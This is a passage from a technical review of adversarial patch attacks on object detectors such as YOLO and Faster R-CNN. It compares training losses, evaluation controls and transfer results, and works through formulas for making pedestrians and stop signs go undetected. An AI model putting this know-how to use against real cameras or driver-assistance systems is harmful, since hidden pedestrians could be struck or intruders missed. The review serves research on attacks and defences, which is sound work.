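To tell whether objects really vanished, a reader should look for a comparison with a blank patch of the same size in the same place, separate counts of misses and false boxes, the confidence and IoU thresholds, and repeated training runs. Papers from 2025 and 2026 are inconsistent about including these.

Liang and colleagues use a grey control and distinguish missing boxes from misplaced ones. Cao and colleagues include random noise in their digital tests. In their road test, they also film the same pedestrian holding blank paper, and the detector finds the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* adds a disappearance rate because its researchers found mAP and average recall too limited on their own. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*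 (2026) still measures digital success by mAP and supports this with example images in which the boxes disappear.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors, but its main results include no grey, white or noise patch. These controls matter for defences as well as attacks, because a defence that blacks out a patch leaves the person just as covered as before. The detector's AP with a blank patch is therefore a fairer target than its AP on a clean image.

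MohajerAnsari and colleagues also report no blank control, even though their patches can overlap the object. They do repeat some settings with different seeds. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* fixes the seed during evaluation, so that every patch appears in the same places on the same images. This makes comparisons between finished patches fairer, but it does not show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained a patch.

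## Which score the patch is trained to lower

In YOLOv2, an attacker can remove a box by lowering either its objectness score or its class score. The detection term of the training loss, L_det, determines which of the two the patch is trained to lower. L_det also combines the scores of hundreds of candidate boxes into one number, and the formula it uses determines which boxes' scores each training step lowers.

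### Objectness, class score or their product

Let o_i be the objectness of candidate box i and p_i its "person" score. Thys and colleagues tried three losses on YOLOv2:

- objectness only: L_det = max over i of o_i
- class score only: L_det = max over i of p_i
- product: L_det = max over i of (o_i × p_i)

They trained patches with each loss, pasted them onto people in the Inria test photographs with the same random transformations as in training, and measured how many people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4.

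| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained on class score only | 77.58% |
| Trained on the product | 39.31% |
| Trained on objectness only | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% because the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs served as the correct answers. Training on objectness alone also gave the lowest average precision, so its lead does not depend on the threshold of 0.4. The patch trained only on the class score hid 22.4% of the people, only 9.5 percentage points more than random noise, which hid 12.9%.

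### How a person becomes a teddy bear

YOLOv2's 80 class scores for a box sum to one, so any probability that "person" loses must go to other classes. Suppose a box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.95 and a "person" score of 0.9, and a patch trained to lower only the class score cuts "person" to 0.1. If "teddy bear" rises to 0.7, the confidence for a teddy bear is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the detector still draws the box but labels it a teddy bear. When Thys and colleagues trained a patch this way, YOLOv2 tended to detect it as another class.

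Making the detector label a person as something else, such as a teddy bear, can be enough for an intruder, because an alarm triggered only by "person" would not go off. It is less useful against a car that brakes automatically, which should stop for any large object in its path, whatever the label.

The patch that came to resemble a teddy bear was trained on the product. A product falls when either factor falls, and its slopes are

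∂(o × p)/∂o = p  and  ∂(o × p)/∂p = o

At the start these slopes are 0.9 for objectness and 0.95 for the class score, so training lowers both about equally. Once the "person" score has dropped to 0.2, the slope for objectness is only 0.2, while the slope for the class score is still 0.95. After that, training mostly lowers the class score, and a pattern that looks like another class does this well. This probably explains why the patch resembled a teddy bear, though Thys and colleagues say only that the teddy bear class "seemed to overpower" the person. They made a second product patch with slightly different settings and did not report the same resemblance, so the outcome may depend on details of the run.

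A patch that imitates a teddy bear transfers less well to detectors trained without that class, since they have no "teddy bear" score to raise. Thys and colleagues found that a patch trained to lower the objectness score depended less on any particular class.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* changes the product so that relabelling no longer helps:

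L_det = max over i of [ o_i × max over k of p_(i,k) ]

where k runs over all classes. For the relabelled pedestrian above, Thys and colleagues' product is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, which looks like success. The any-class product is 0.665, and its slope for objectness is 0.7, so training still has a strong reason to remove the box itself.

Using objectness alone has a different weakness, because the loss takes the highest objectness anywhere in the image, whatever the object is. If the highest score is 0.98, from a parked car far from the patch, changing the patch's pixels can do little to lower the loss. Multiplying by the "person" score avoids this, because a car's "person" score is close to zero. The Inria photographs mostly show pedestrians, so the problem would seldom have arisen there, but it could matter on busy street scenes.

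### The highest box or all the boxes

Take three overlapping boxes on one person, each with a "person" score of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.4:

| Box | Objectness | Final score | Gradient under the maximum | Gradient under a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.855 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0 | 1 |

If a patch lowers only box A's score, for example to 0.1, B and C still pass the threshold. NMS keeps B, and the detector reports the person with a confidence of 0.63. If the patch also lowers B's score, C still passes the threshold by 0.005.

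The gradients in the table are with respect to the final scores. Under the maximum, only A gets a gradient. Training lowers A until it falls below 0.63, then starts lowering B, and starts lowering C once both are below 0.405. In practice the three boxes cover many of the same pixels, so a change that lowers A will often lower B and C too. When it doesn't, training may alternate between boxes, lowering one score while another rises again.

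Eykholt and colleagues used the maximum to hide stop signs from YOLOv2:

J = max over s, b of P(s, b, y)

Here s runs over the 361 grid cells, b runs over the five boxes in each cell, and y is the class "stop sign". This loss matches the goal closely, because it falls below the threshold only when every box's score does. But the paper's definition of P is ambiguous. The paper compares P with the detection threshold, which YOLOv2 applies to the product of objectness and class score, but in its attack that creates false stop signs, P stands for the class score alone.

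Summing the scores gives every box a gradient at once, but it can rank patches wrongly. Suppose one patch lowers the scores of B and C to 0 and leaves A at 0.855, while another lowers all three to 0.39. The sums are 0.855 and 1.17, so the first patch has the lower loss, but the detector misses the person only with the second. The maximum ranks the patches correctly, with 0.855 for the first and 0.39 for the second. In this example, the sum of the squared scores does too, with 0.73 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

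*AdvART* (2023), an attack that disguises its patches as art, uses the maximum of the product to speed up training. This probably saves little time, since one backward pass through the detector can compute the gradient for all the boxes.

### The squared hinge

Wu and colleagues add up squares over all candidate boxes, but leave out boxes that already score low enough:

L_obj(P) = E over θ, I of [ sum over i of max(S_i + 1, 0)² ]

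S_i is the raw score of box i before the detector converts it into a probability, θ is the random transformation, and I is the image. The detector finds an object in box i when S_i is positive. The function is called a squared hinge because it is flat up to −1 and then curves upwards.

The table applies it to four boxes. The probabilities are for a detector that uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−S)), as YOLO does for objectness.

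| Raw score S | Probability | Squared hinge | Slope of the hinge | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 3.2² = 10.24 | 6.4 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1² = 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 1 | 0.24 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The hinge pushes hardest on the strongest box and not at all on the weakest. A plain sum of probabilities pushes on the box at −3 about half as hard as on the box at 2.2 (last column), because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Most boxes in an image resemble the one at −3, so together they could take up much of the patch's limited capacity. Wu and colleagues give this as their reason for the cut-off.

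The +1 adds a safety margin by making training lower a box's raw score until it reaches −1, a probability of 0.27. Without it, training would stop at a raw score of 0, a probability of 0.5, which is still above many thresholds.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues attack YOLOv3 with a simpler, related loss, the average of max(O, 0) over the detector's boxes, where O is the objectness score. If O is the raw score, the loss stops lowering a box's score once its probability reaches 0.5. This is also their detection threshold, so the loss has no margin.

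The name "objectness loss" can mislead because Wu and colleagues use S to mean general objectness in a two-stage detector but the strength of the "person" class in a one-stage detector. Their patch for YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, is therefore not a second test of the objectness-only loss that worked best for Thys and colleagues.

### Disturbing the hidden layers

All these losses act on the detector's output. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, also lowered two output scores but added a term that acts on the hidden layers, the intermediate stages where the network builds its description of the image. They call the method feature-interference reinforcement. They argue that if the pattern disturbs the features of a stop sign early, fewer of those features reach the output, so the attack should keep working through more changes of distance and angle.

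They compute the term as follows:

1. Run the detector on two copies of an image that differ only in the pattern on the stop sign.
2. From the same hidden layer in each run, cut out the part of the feature map that corresponds to the sign. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, so scaling the sign's coordinates is enough. If the map is 32 times smaller than the image, a sign that spans pixels 128 to 224 across and 96 to 192 down becomes a block of 3 by 3 positions.
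3. Average each channel over the block. With 256 channels, this turns a 3 × 3 × 256 block into a list of 256 numbers. Normalise the list.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two lists, v for the clean sign and v′ for the altered one: D = sum over k of (v_k − v′_k)².

The complete loss is

L = α × C + β × p + c × (1/D)

where C is the box confidence, p is the probability of "stop sign", and the weights are α = 1, β = 1 and c = 0.1. Training minimises L, so putting D in the denominator makes it increase the difference between the features. When D is 0.1, the last term equals 1, as much as C or p can ever contribute. When D reaches 1, the term has shrunk to 0.1. The feature term therefore matters most early in training, and the output scores dominate later.

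Using every hidden layer would make the optimisation too complex, so Zhao and colleagues used one layer from YOLOv3's feature extractor for each feature map size. The earlier layers usually have larger gradients, which could overwhelm the other two terms, so c needs tuning.

D measures how far the features have moved but not in which direction. A pattern could change them a great deal while the detector still reports a stop sign with high confidence, so the feature term cannot replace the other two. Its contribution is modest. Zhao and colleagues credit it with 7% "in the increase of the distance and the angle", which could mean a range 7% longer or 7% of the total improvement.

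### Losses that also move the box

Several recent losses include the IoU between a candidate box and the person's true box. Cao and colleagues multiply it by both scores:

L_det = max over i of [ o_i × p_i × IoU(box_i, largest person) ]

The maximum is taken over the ten boxes with the highest product of objectness and class score, and training averages the result over a batch of images. The largest person was chosen because that person is usually closest to the car. In a pilot experiment, minimising IoU alone failed even on a single image. IoU fell to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to report the person.

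Multiplying confidence by IoU can make the loss select the wrong box. Suppose the detector's confidence threshold is 0.4, and a box around the head and chest has a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.4, giving a product of 0.24. A box around the whole body has a confidence of 0.35 and an IoU of 0.9, giving a product of 0.315. The loss selects the whole-body box, which the detector would discard anyway, and does not train the patch to lower the confidence of the partial box, which the detector would report. By Cao and colleagues' own measure, any overlapping box means that the person has not vanished.

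In most tests, their patches still hid people more often than those from T-SEA, which lowers only objectness. This advantage may not be due to the loss alone, because they also padded some training images to make people look smaller relative to the scene. When they compared losses separately, the full product did better than IoU alone, class score times IoU, or objectness times IoU. They did not test a version without IoU, so it is unclear how much the overlap term adds.

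*Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds the three quantities instead of multiplying them:

L_det = sum of [ λ₁ × p + λ₂ × o + λ₃ × IoU ]

The choice between the product and the sum matters once one score is low. If a box has an objectness of 0.02 and a "person" score of 0.9, the product is 0.018 and the detector will discard the box. The equally weighted sum of the same scores is 0.92, so training continues to adjust the patch to suppress a box that the detector already discards.

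*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents an attack called TriPatch, whose loss has three detection terms. The first is the mean confidence of all "person" boxes above a threshold. The second is the average IoU between these boxes and the true ones, weighted by confidence. The third is meant to disrupt NMS:

L_nms = average over pairs i, j of [ log(1 + e^(IoU(i,j) − τ)) × c_i × c_j ]

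Here c_i and c_j are the confidences of two boxes among the highest-scoring ones, and τ is the overlap above which NMS deletes the weaker box, typically 0.5. The term rewards only spreading the boxes out, although the paper says it encourages them either to spread out or to overlap enough to suppress each other. For boxes with confidences of 0.855 and 0.63 and an IoU of 0.8, the term is 0.46. If the IoU drops to 0.3 with the same confidences, the term falls to 0.32, but NMS now keeps both boxes, so the detector reports the person twice.

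The term can also fall because the confidences fall, which helps hide the person. In the paper's tests, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5. But the tests measured mAP, which extra or misplaced boxes can also lower, so they do not show that the overlap and NMS terms make the detector miss more people.

### Confidence weights and ensembles

A loss can also give boxes or detectors different weights. TriPatch's second term, for example, gives more weight to boxes with higher confidence. In the simplest case, a box's weight is its own confidence, so the loss becomes a sum of squared confidences, which favours attacking high-confidence boxes much as the squared hinge does.

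In *Invisibility Spell*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2024) use the target's confidence to adjust the weights during training. They designed their loss for YOLOv5 because they say earlier attacks no longer worked on it. Their patch cut YOLOv5's mAP from 71.24% to 2.86%, but this result reflects the whole method, not just the weighting.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, weight detectors instead of boxes. They train one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together:

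L = sum over m of α_m × L_m

where L_m is the loss on detector m and α_m its weight. Within each L_m, they multiply the average objectness by a classification loss. After each step they update the weights by

α_m ← α_m − η × ∂L/∂α_m

and rescale them. The derivative of L with respect to α_m is simply L_m, so the detector with the larger loss loses more weight. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. The weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling them to sum to one. Training thus shifts towards the detector that the patch already fools better. Zhu and colleagues intend this, to stop one difficult model from dominating, but an attacker who needs to beat every detector might want the opposite.

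Removing the adaptive weights had a tiny effect in any case. On COCO images, it raised mAP by 0.29 points on YOLOv5, 0.39 on Faster R-CNN and 0.10 on SSD, another one-stage detector, which was not used for training. Differences this small could come from the random seed. Adding SSD as a third training model lowered the average mAP over the three detectors from 28.32 to 27.65 but took much more computation.

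### Whether the 2019 ranking held

Thys and colleagues found that lowering objectness worked best, followed by the product of objectness and the class score, then the class score alone. The most similar experiment is in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which trained patches with each of the three losses to hide snacks and fruit from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The product worked best in every case. Of the two single scores, objectness was the better target on YOLOv5, while the class score was better on Faster R-CNN, which uses objectness only to select proposals.

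Lapid and colleagues had already found that the product worked better than objectness alone in their black-box attack, and reasoned that it better reflects the detector's overall confidence that a person is present. In preliminary tests on YOLOv3, Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that the objectness part of the detector's training loss affected the attack more than the class or box-position parts, which is consistent with part of the 2019 result.

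Zhu and colleagues' results also differ by detector. When they removed the classification loss, mAP on Faster R-CNN rose from 29.27 to 34.23, so the attack became clearly weaker. The attack did a little better on the other two detectors, with mAP falling from 23.61 to 23.32 on YOLOv5 and from 32.08 to 30.29 on SSD.

Lowering the class score is therefore the least effective of the three options on YOLO models with a separate objectness score, but not on Faster R-CNN. The finding that lowering objectness works better than lowering the product has not held up, even on YOLO. Part of the reason may be that the studies define "product" differently. The 2025 test used the any-class version, so a patch could not lower the score just by making the detector call a person a teddy bear, whereas Thys and colleagues multiplied objectness by the "person" score alone. None of these studies compared the two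 versions on the same detector, so this explanation is untested.

Comparing finished attacks cannot show which target score works best, because the attacks differ in much more than the loss. Cao and colleagues tested two patches on YOLOv2, one from Thys and colleagues and one from T-SEA. Both had been trained on that detector to lower objectness, but mAP was 76.3 with the first patch and 20.7 with the second, compared with 81.7 for random noise. That gap is far larger than most of the gains that papers attribute to a new loss.

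Researchers have not settled on one score. Among the earlier attacks that Cao and colleagues list, some lower objectness alone, others lower the product of objectness and class score, and one lowers the class score alone. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) trains on YOLOv2 with the maximum objectness loss from 2019. Its stated reason for using YOLOv2 is comparison with earlier work, so its use of the 2019 loss is weak evidence that this loss is still the best one for newer detectors.

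## Why YOLO and Faster R-CNN respond differently

Lowering a box's objectness enough removes the box from YOLOv2's output. The same drop may not change Faster R-CNN's output, because objectness there affects only which proposals reach the second stage.

An attacker can hide a pedestrian from Faster R-CNN by keeping every well-placed box from reaching the second stage, or by making the second stage classify each of those boxes as "background". Making it choose another object class would only mislabel the pedestrian.

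### The RPN keeps a fixed number of proposals

The RPN that Ren and colleagues designed has no minimum score, so after NMS the detector passes on the top N proposals, however low their objectness. Standard implementations do the same. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* shows that the torchvision library keeps at most 1,000 proposals by default and sets the RPN score threshold to 0. Debian's *rpn.py*, a copy of torchvision's RPN code, compares that threshold with probabilities, which are never below 0, so the threshold removes nothing. The Detectron2 library also keeps up to 1,000 proposals after NMS, and its default settings include no RPN score threshold.

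What counts is therefore a proposal's rank. If s(N) is the Nth highest objectness after NMS, box i reaches the second stage when

s(i) ≥ s(N)

Lowering every raw score by the same amount lowers both sides together, and the same N proposals go through.

Suppose the best box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.98 and a "person" score of 0.9, and the 1,000th-ranked proposal, somewhere on the road, has an objectness of 0.01. A patch cuts the pedestrian's objectness to 0.10 but leaves the "person" score unchanged. In YOLOv2, the box's confidence is now 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it is discarded at the default threshold of 0.25. In Faster R-CNN, the box still ranks far above the one on the road, so it reaches the second stage and is detected as a person with a confidence of 0.9. To remove the pedestrian at the first stage, the patch would have to push the objectness of this box, and of every other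 box that fits the pedestrian reasonably well, below 0.01.

A patch on a pedestrian mostly affects nearby boxes, so it can change the ranking. But a typical photograph contains far fewer than 1,000 objects, and many of the 1,000 places go to boxes on empty background. The pedestrian's boxes have to fall far down the ranking before background boxes push them out of the top 1,000.

A feature pyramid can make this even harder for very large objects. It gives the RPN several feature maps at different resolutions, and torchvision first selects the top 1,000 candidates on each map separately. For an image of 800 by 1,333 pixels, the coarsest map has 13 by 21 positions with three candidates each, or 819 candidates, so all of them pass the first cut, however low their scores. After NMS, a second cut keeps the best 1,000 from all the maps together, and a low score can still remove a box at that stage.

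The ranking step also limits what an attacker can learn from the second stage. The code that Debian distributes treats the proposals' scores and positions as constants when it computes gradients. A loss on the final class probabilities can still change the patch, because its gradient flows back through the feature map inside each box, but that gradient doesn't show how to stop the RPN from proposing the box. For that, the attacker needs a separate loss on the RPN's raw output.

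### Attacking the first stage

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, designed such a loss. They changed every pixel of an image slightly and did not use a patch. At each step, their method picks out the "positive" proposals, which have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and an objectness above 0.4. It then minimises

L = sum over positive j of [ log s(j) + (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)² ]

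where s(j) is the objectness of proposal j, and Δx, Δy, Δw and Δh are the RPN's adjustments to that box's position and size. The first term lowers the score. The others pull the adjustments towards τ, which is set to 100,000, so that the box no longer fits the object. The attack runs for up to 210 steps and stops early if no positive proposals remain.

With VGG16 as the backbone (the network that computes the feature map), an attack on the region proposal network (RPN) cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 59.2% to 5.1%. Random noise lowered it only to 58.7%. The RPN is therefore a workable target for an attacker who has its weights and can change the whole image.

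Moving the boxes probably contributed a good deal. The cut-off of 0.4 is an absolute score, and a proposal at 0.39 would usually still rank high enough to reach the second stage. A box that has moved off the object is useless to that stage even if it ranks first. In Ren and colleagues' tests with 300 proposals, mAP fell from 56.8% to 52.1% when they left the boxes at their template shapes and positions instead of adjusting them. Li and colleagues report results only for the combined loss, so the contribution of each part is unclear.

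It is also unclear which stage missed the objects. Both stages use the same feature map, so a change that lowers the RPN's scores can also disturb the features that the second stage classifies. mAP alone cannot separate these two effects, but one could do so by counting how many well-placed proposals still reached the second stage.

### ShapeShifter and the second stage

ShapeShifter, the attack by Chen and colleagues, works on the classification of every surviving proposal. Its objective is

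minimise over P: E over I, t of [ (1/m) × sum over i of L(r_i, y) ] + c × ‖P − P₀‖²

Here P is the pattern on the stop sign, I a background image and t a random transformation. The RPN returns m proposals, and L(r_i, y) is low when the second stage assigns proposal r_i to the attacker's target class y. The last term keeps the pattern close to P₀, an ordinary stop sign. A smaller c allows a more visible pattern, which survives printing and filming better.

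The pruning of proposals has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues worked around it:

1. Paste the current pattern into a background image, with a random size and angle, and run the RPN.
2. Take the proposals that survive pruning and hold them fixed.
3. Average the classification loss over all of them.
4. Change the pattern to reduce that loss, then return to step 1.

Chen and colleagues found this approximation good enough in practice.

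As in YOLO, a loss averaged over proposals can be low even when the patch fails on one box. The usual classification loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the class the attacker wants, reduces this problem. A proposal with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, about 44 times as much. Proposals that the patch has not yet fooled therefore strongly influence training.

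Setting y to "background" would make this a vanishing attack. Chen and colleagues instead made one pattern to be detected as "person", one to be detected as "sports ball", and one with no particular target. They changed only the red part of the sign, leaving the white lettering readable. They then put each printed sign next to a real one in a car park and filmed both from a car approaching slowly from about 200 feet away. The table counts frames by what Faster R-CNN detected at the printed sign, at a confidence threshold of 30%.

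| Pattern | Frames | Stop sign | Another class | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame but reported nothing at the printed sign in most frames, although Chen and colleagues had not targeted the "background" class. The second stage's probabilities sum to one, but the probability of "stop sign" can fall without any other object class reaching the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the detector reports nothing if "stop sign" drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest is split among "clock" (0.25), "cake" (0.2) and "background" (0.45).

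The pattern with no target behaved differently indoors. In 15 photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet, the detector labelled the sign a clock in nine and missed it in only one. Distance may explain part of the difference, since the car started much further away. The same pattern can make the detector mislabel the sign in one setting and miss it in another, so the loss alone does not determine which result an attacker gets.

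### A patch that works better on someone else's detector

The most informative comparison of the two designs comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained patches on several detectors and tested each patch on all of them. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. R50-C4 proposes regions from a single feature map, and R50-FPN uses a feature pyramid. The table gives AP for people on COCO, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

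| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Trained on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch brought R50-FPN down to 21.5, slightly below the 23.5 from the patch trained on R50-FPN itself. The R50-FPN patch transferred much less well to YOLO, leaving YOLOv3 at 40.2, compared with 18.1 for the YOLOv2 patch. On R50-C4, the patches from R50-FPN and YOLOv2 both worked better than the patch trained on R50-C4 itself.

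An attacker who has a detector's weights should be able to attack it at least as well as one who doesn't. When a patch trained on another detector works better than one trained on the target, the most likely explanation is that training on the target went badly. Two further results from Wu and colleagues support this. When they trained the YOLOv2 patch further on R50-FPN, AP on R50-FPN rose from 21.5 to 24.2, so the extra training weakened the attack on the model it targeted. Training a patch on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN together gave an AP of 23.2, also worse than training on YOLOv2 alone.

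The loss may partly explain the difference. For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues lowered the RPN's objectness scores, using a squared hinge that ignores any box whose probability is already below 0.27. This works for YOLO, because a box at 0.27 is close to being discarded. An RPN usually still sends such a box to the second stage, because so much of the image scores lower. The loss can therefore reach zero while all of the person's proposals still get through. The patches still worked much better than grey ones, so they either pushed scores well below the cut-off or disturbed the second stage through the shared feature map.

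Wu and colleagues also trained the YOLO patches to lower the "person" score instead of general objectness. A pattern that removes the visual evidence for a person might harm both stages of Faster R-CNN, whereas the second stage can still recognise the person if the pattern lowers only general objectness, unless it also happens to disrupt that recognition. This explanation is untested because Wu and colleagues did not train a patch on the second stage's "person" probability.

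The detectors also differed in image size. The YOLO detectors received images of 640 by 640 pixels in both training and testing. For Faster R-CNN, the shortest side was 250 pixels in training and 800 in testing, so the patch appeared 3.2 times as large in the test as in the images used to train it. Wu and colleagues chose the smaller training size because it gave more effective attacks, so training at 800 would probably not have helped. An image at 800 has about ten times as many positions for candidate boxes as one at 250 (3.2² ≈ 10), which may make the optimisation harder.

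The small training images could still explain the poor transfer to YOLOv3. At 250 pixels, a patch on a person is so small that its fine detail has almost no effect, and training can shape only coarse patterns. YOLOv3 at 640 pixels may respond to fine detail that the Faster R-CNN patches lack. Training a YOLOv2 patch at 250 pixels, or an R50-FPN patch at 640, would test this.

A patch can fail to transfer even between detectors of the same design. Wu and colleagues also retrained each detector from scratch, keeping its design but changing its weights. Most patches worked about as well on the retrained copies, but the YOLOv3 patch was much weaker, with an AP of 17.8 on the original YOLOv3 and 36.1 on the retrained one. The R50-FPN patch did only slightly worse on the same copy, with an AP of 40.3.

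Faster R-CNN does look somewhat harder to fool after allowing for occlusion. With the most effective of the four trained patches for each detector, the pattern removed 54% of the AP that remained with a grey patch on R50-C4 and 57% on R50-FPN, compared with 78% on YOLOv2 and 73% on YOLOv3. However, the patches tested included some that had trained well on a YOLO model but none that had trained well on Faster R-CNN.

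### Whether two-stage detectors are more robust

Two-stage detectors are not always more robust. In June 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues reported that Faster R-CNN was less robust than YOLOv5 to PatchBandit, their black-box attack. PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image and searches for the best position and pattern, enlarging the patch only when progress stalls. They also tested it on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

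| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size chosen by the attack | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Fixed at 160 by 160 pixels | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
| Fixed at 80 by 80 pixels | 48.2% | 66.2% | 36.0% |

When the attack set the patch size, the median patch covered 0.92% of the image on Faster R-CNN and 8.32% on the other two detectors. Faster R-CNN was also the easiest to attack at both fixed sizes, so larger patches do not explain the attack's higher success rate on it.

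These rates depend only on the confidence of the image's original top class, so they can count attacks where the detector still draws a box with another label, and they don't measure how often objects vanish. In one of their examples, a boat at 0.91 becomes a cat at 0.92. This rule may favour attacks on Faster R-CNN, because its class probabilities sum to one and raising "cat" therefore lowers "boat". YOLOv5 scores each class independently and can give a box high scores for both.

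The Faster R-CNN results are also inconsistent. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a confidence drop of 0.075 for that detector, but every success requires a drop of at least 0.25. With successes in 89.7% of images, neither the median nor the mean drop could be as low as 0.075. The 0.075 figure may measure something else, or the success count may be wrong. Their median query count for YOLOv5 also differs between tables, at 1,079 in one and 49 in another. The ranking of the three detectors is therefore weaker evidence than its large margins suggest.

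*DisPatch* provides a more direct comparison. It retrained three existing attacks on each detector before testing its defence. The table gives mAP on the Inria photographs with no defence applied.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 96.3 | 94.5 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 49.8 | 51.0 | 65.6 |
| Natural-looking patch | 70.7 | 71.3 | 87.7 |
| Clothing texture | 74.7 | 59.8 | 87.1 |

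YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN ended up with almost the same mAP under two of the attacks, and Faster R-CNN did clearly worse under the third. Since Faster R-CNN started with a higher mAP, it lost more than YOLOv3 each time. There is no evidence here that its second stage protected it. The transformer-based detector, DETR, was the most robust under all three attacks, which agrees with PatchBandit's result for YOLOS. However, an attack developed on YOLO may just be less effective against DETR.

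Faster R-CNN can look much more robust when the attacker has trained on a different detector. Huang, Ren and colleagues (*AdvSerial*, 2026) designed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a street. Their patterns trained on YOLO detectors had success rates of 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN, while the one trained on YOLOv5 reached 87.05% on YOLOv2. The researchers attribute the gap to the mismatch between the two architectures.

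That mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because other patches transfer easily despite it. The YOLOv2 patch by Wu and colleagues did, as did the one by Cao and colleagues, which harmed Faster R-CNN far more than random noise did. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *AdvSerial* differs from these tests in camera angle, clothing shape and success criterion, any of which could affect the results. Using Faster R-CNN does not guarantee safety from patches made for YOLO.

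### What else differs between the detectors

None of these comparisons changes only the number of stages. A test that isolated this difference would give a one-stage and a two-stage detector the same backbone, feature pyramid, training data and image size, and would train a patch on each detector's final "person" score. Wu and colleagues came closest with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that they built on the same ResNet-50 backbone as R50-FPN. Their patches also sharply reduced RetinaNet's AP, but they trained none of the patches on it.

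The effect of the feature pyramid is easier to isolate because R50-C4 and R50-FPN share a backbone. The patch trained on YOLOv2 left them at 21.1 and 21.5, so the pyramid gave no visible protection. The pyramid mattered more when it was part of the model used to train the patch. The patch trained on R50-FPN brought YOLOv2 down to 22.6, while the one trained on R50-C4 left it at 37.9. Training against features at several resolutions may produce a pattern that works on more detectors, but a single pair of patches is weak evidence for this.

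Changing the backbone can matter more than changing the number of stages. Li and colleagues made a perturbation that cut the mAP of the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN to 5.1%. The same perturbation lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 version only from 59.5% to 47.9%, although both models have two stages and an RPN. Their perturbation for a MobileNet version barely affected the VGG16 version, which kept an mAP of 56.8%.

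ShapeShifter's "person" pattern gives a similar result. Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs through other detectors and counted those in which each detector still found a stop sign. Neither the number of stages nor the name of the backbone predicts the counts. SSD, a one-stage detector, found the sign in only 2 photographs with a MobileNet-v2 backbone but in 11 with Inception-v2, the same backbone as the model under attack. Faster R-CNN, which has two stages, found it in 13 with ResNet-50 but in only 1 with Inception-ResNet-v2.

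Resolution can change the outcome even when the printed patch and the video are identical. *DisPatch* gives 416 by 416 pixels as YOLOv3's input size, while torchvision's Faster R-CNN resizes an image until its shortest side is 800 pixels or its longest is 1,333. A patch 100 pixels wide in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is then about 22 pixels wide for YOLOv3 and 69 for Faster R-CNN. The larger input preserves more detail in both the pattern, which helps the attack, and the person, which helps the detector. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the patch and on how far away the person is.

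The confidence threshold can make two detectors look different when a patch affects them equally. In its tests with printed patches, *DisPatch* counted a person as hidden if no box had both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person's true box. Patches trained on the detector being tested hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting, but from Faster R-CNN in only 36% to 43%. In the digital tests, the same attack affected the two detectors about equally.

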